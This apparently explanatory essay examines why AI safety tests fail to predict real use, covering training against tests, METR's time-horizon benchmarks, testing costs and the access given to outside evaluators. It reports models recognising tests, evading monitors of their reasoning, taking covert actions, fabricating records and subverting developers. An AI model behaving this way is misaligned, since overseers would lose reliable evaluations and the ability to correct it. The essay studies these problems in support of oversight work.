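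Some harm never appears in the records. A user may thank the model for bad medical advice and act on it after the transcript ends, or a subtle flaw in a program may cause it to fail a year later. OpenAI also relies on models' written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, and warns that it may miss this misbehaviour if future models reason less openly. The measured rate of misbehaviour in use would then fall even if the actual rate stayed the same.

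A developer's first system of a new kind has no records of past use to compare with. The software company has no logs until its assistant starts work, and OpenAI's replays depend on conversations with an earlier model. Even a developer with years of records may find that people use a more capable model, or one with new tools, for different work. OpenAI found that using the most recent conversations reduces the error this causes. A developer without records can use public sessions, as Zhang did, or start with a small trial and treat its first forecasts as guesses.

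A developer can't measure how often a model causes the worst harms in use, because that would mean letting them happen. It can check whether its tests correctly predict milder misconduct in use, such as altering checks or fabricating records. If they do, the developer has some reason to trust the same methods for more dangerous behaviour. However, the model may recognise tests of dangerous behaviour more easily and may have more to gain from passing them.

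## Why the gap persists: training against tests, cost, access and incentives

Evaluators already know how to fix many of their tests by writing more realistic tasks, sampling more answers and comparing the results with logs of real use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them. Even a good test can become less informative once a developer starts training against it.

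### Training away the failures that tests show

Suppose the coding assistant can fail in 100 harmful ways, all equally common in use. The company's tests show 60 of them and miss 40. The developer then trains the assistant until the tests show only six. That result is compatible with three very different outcomes:

| Effect of the training | Failures the tests show | Failures they miss | Total in use |
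|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Removes only failures the tests show | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Removes hidden failures at the same rate | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Teaches the assistant to recognise the tests | 6 | 94 | 100 |

If the training removes only failures the tests detect, the assistant is safer, with 46 ways to fail instead of 100. But the tests now miss 87% of the remaining failures, compared with 40% before. A company that assumed its tests still caught 60% of failures would estimate that ten were left. This can happen without anyone cheating, because fixing only the detected failures increases the share that the tests miss.

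The argument fails if the fix generalises, because the hidden failures then shrink along with the visible ones. To check for this, the company might train the assistant on tests that show 30 of the 60 failures and hold back the tests that show the other 30. The fix has carried over to situations the assistant never practised on if the failures in the held-out tests also fall to about three, but not if about 30 remain.

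Held-out tests can't rule out that the assistant has learned to recognise tests, since it would probably recognise them as well as the ones used in training. They also become less informative with repeated use. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the best held-out score has selected for performance on those tests, even though it never trained on them.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports that training cut covert actions about 30-fold in some models, but the cause of the improvement is partly unclear. The researchers taught the models to read and reason about written safety principles before acting. This gives some reason to expect the improvement to generalise, because a principle can cover more situations than the tests do. However, the experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning suggest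 that part of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

An unchanged score can be ambiguous too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if recognising tests raised the newer model's scores, but models sometimes do worse in tests than in use, so evaluators need to measure whether recognition raises or lowers scores.

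### Models that outgrow the test

Tests also become less useful when models solve nearly every task in them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, notes that benchmarks are reaching this point increasingly quickly. Measuring tasks by how long they take people was meant to put weak and strong models on a common scale, but this still requires tasks that the strongest models fail.

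METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In February, METR (2026) described even its expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The reason lies in the curve that METR fits to the results, with its 50% horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$. METR (2026) gives the task length that a model completes with probability $p$ as

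$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a success rate of 80%, this rearranges to $h=t_{80}\times 4^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them. Its 50% horizon is 32 hours if $\beta$ is 2, 64 hours if $\beta$ is 1, and 256 hours if $\beta$ is 0.5. Evaluators would need tasks longer than any in the set to tell which slope is right, so they have to infer the slope from shorter ones.

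METR calculates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks. When there are few long tasks, some samples contain hardly any long tasks that the model failed, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. The upper limit for a model near the top of the scale can therefore be very high even if nobody has made a mistake.

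METR released newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a test set with tasks ten times as long would stay useful for only about another year, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

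The new tasks also test judgment, which is harder to score. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer that looked only at the time horizon would miss these weaknesses.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so overstate what models can do in real research. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's own records and finds that, from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecast. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that METR's figures are wrong for its own tasks. METR itself says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much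 worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. A saturated test can therefore understate a model's skill at tidy tasks and still overstate how useful it is at work.

### What longer tests cost

METR measures how long most of its tasks take people by hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For illustration, paying three people $100 an hour would cost $300 for a one-hour task and $12,000 for a 40-hour task, or $600,000 for 50 of the 40-hour tasks. The bill also includes failed attempts, even though METR averages only the times of people who succeed.

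For some tasks METR uses experts' estimates instead. These are much cheaper, but if experts guess twice the true time for every task, the model's horizon doubles too. METR thinks even its measured times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day.

Measuring higher reliability would cost even more. METR doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, because that would require many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Yet a company that lets its AI assistant change important software may care more about the 99% figure than the 50% one.

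Computing also adds to the cost of testing. In its hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks could use almost 18 billion tokens, which would cost nearly $90,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. A large developer can easily afford to test one model this way, but less easily every combination of tools, instructions and safeguards.

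Time is often the tighter limit. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the whole set takes a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks often force restarts, and several people then check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate, and says it sometimes skips releases because its capacity is limited.

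Trials with people take longer still, and O'Brien notes that they are hard to fit into the period before a release. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, longer than the gap of about seven weeks between Anthropic's releases of Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

More money would help with some of this. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It can use the money to hire people and build tasks, but money won't get it access to a model that a developer doesn't want to share.

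### What outside evaluators get to see

Access has grown considerably since 2025. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. These tests let outsiders apply their own methods, but a model's answers reveal little about how the developer trained it.

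Anthropic gave more access in its 2025 pilot review, for which METR (2025) received an unredacted copy of the company's sabotage report and a draft of an internal critique, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a later review in which METR saw five passages left out of the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on several developers' most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

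These arrangements were not typical. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time. O'Brien asks for access to models' internal activity, information about training data and how the developer will deploy the model, and the results of internal tests.

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows what deeper access can add. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small given the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that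 someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

Some evidence from inside a company is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

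The access reduced METR's uncertainty, but readers of the report can check much less of it than METR could. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

### Who chooses the tests

Developers still choose, run and report most tests of their own models. They have good reasons to do much of this work, because they know how they trained the model, can test it long before release and can correct a fault as soon as they find it. They also have reasons to limit what outsiders see. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that some safety information could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets.

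Attackers can also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but an evaluator with a developer's unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

A developer pays for a delay, but much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. In an invented example, another two weeks of testing would cost a company $140 million in lost sales and have a 1% chance of preventing $50 billion in damage. The expected benefit is $500 million, so the test is worth running. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected benefit is $50 million, and it loses money by testing. Developers do sometimes accept delays, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its long-running model from internal use,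 but a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that an ambiguous result is good enough.

Legal liability could change this calculation by making the developer pay for more of the damage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. In the lawsuit, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company put growth ahead of safety.

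Paying outsiders doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable way to fund their work. Evaluators chosen and paid by developers may worry that reporting bad news will lose them the next contract.

Employees can also be discouraged from talking to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations. Whichever account is right, evaluators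 will learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to them.

### Rules and roadmaps

Governments could require outside testing, but most current arrangements are voluntary or vague. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice, and they propose a common way of describing types and levels of access. Without a common description, a company could call a few days of ordinary chat access appropriate, while an evaluator could use the same word to ask for access to the model's internals.

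*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site as its authors' own opinion, recommends that people who develop and use AI:

1. balance standard tests with ones adapted to particular languages, cultures and uses
2. test throughout a system's life
3. build a supply of qualified examiners and ways to explain their results
4. adapt tests to the different roles of developers and the companies that use their models
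5. develop the tests through an efficient process with broad participation

The second step would help with systems that change after release, and the third with the shortage of evaluators. But the roadmap doesn't specify whether testing should be compulsory, who should pay for it, or what should happen if a developer ignores a bad result. It also includes no evidence from places that have already followed the steps. The steps are sensible, but they would change a developer's incentives only if someone attached consequences to them.

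The roadmap counts 11 jurisdictions that have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies since the UK and the United States did so in 2023. The US body has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord that commits them to using independent auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary too, and that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can investigate and publish.

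### Evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the developers. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" soon afterwards. By late November both companies had started, on different terms.

Six METR researchers at Anthropic have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute the redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. The redactions in METR's November report suggest that redacting even a few categories can remove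 a lot of evidence, though METR began that work two months before Anthropic announced these terms.

Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Not all its partners meet these conditions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with a lower level of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, also tests Anthropic's models. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

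Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

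Apollo's six-person team has four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim is the hardest to check from outside because it depends on training records the public never sees.

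NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

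OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule on confirmation could prevent mistakes based on casual remarks. But evaluators often rely on such remarks to learn what to look for, and employees may be less candid if they know the company will be involved.

The best evidence that inside access works comes from two shorter exercises. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported similar results after two people spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitors. A vulnerability is easier to verify than a judgment about a model's motives, and the developer can repair it and ask the evaluators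 to try again. METR's written reviews may also affect what companies publish, although a revised report may leave the model and its safeguards unchanged. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise its public risk report to reflect changes that METR had already considered in an updated review.
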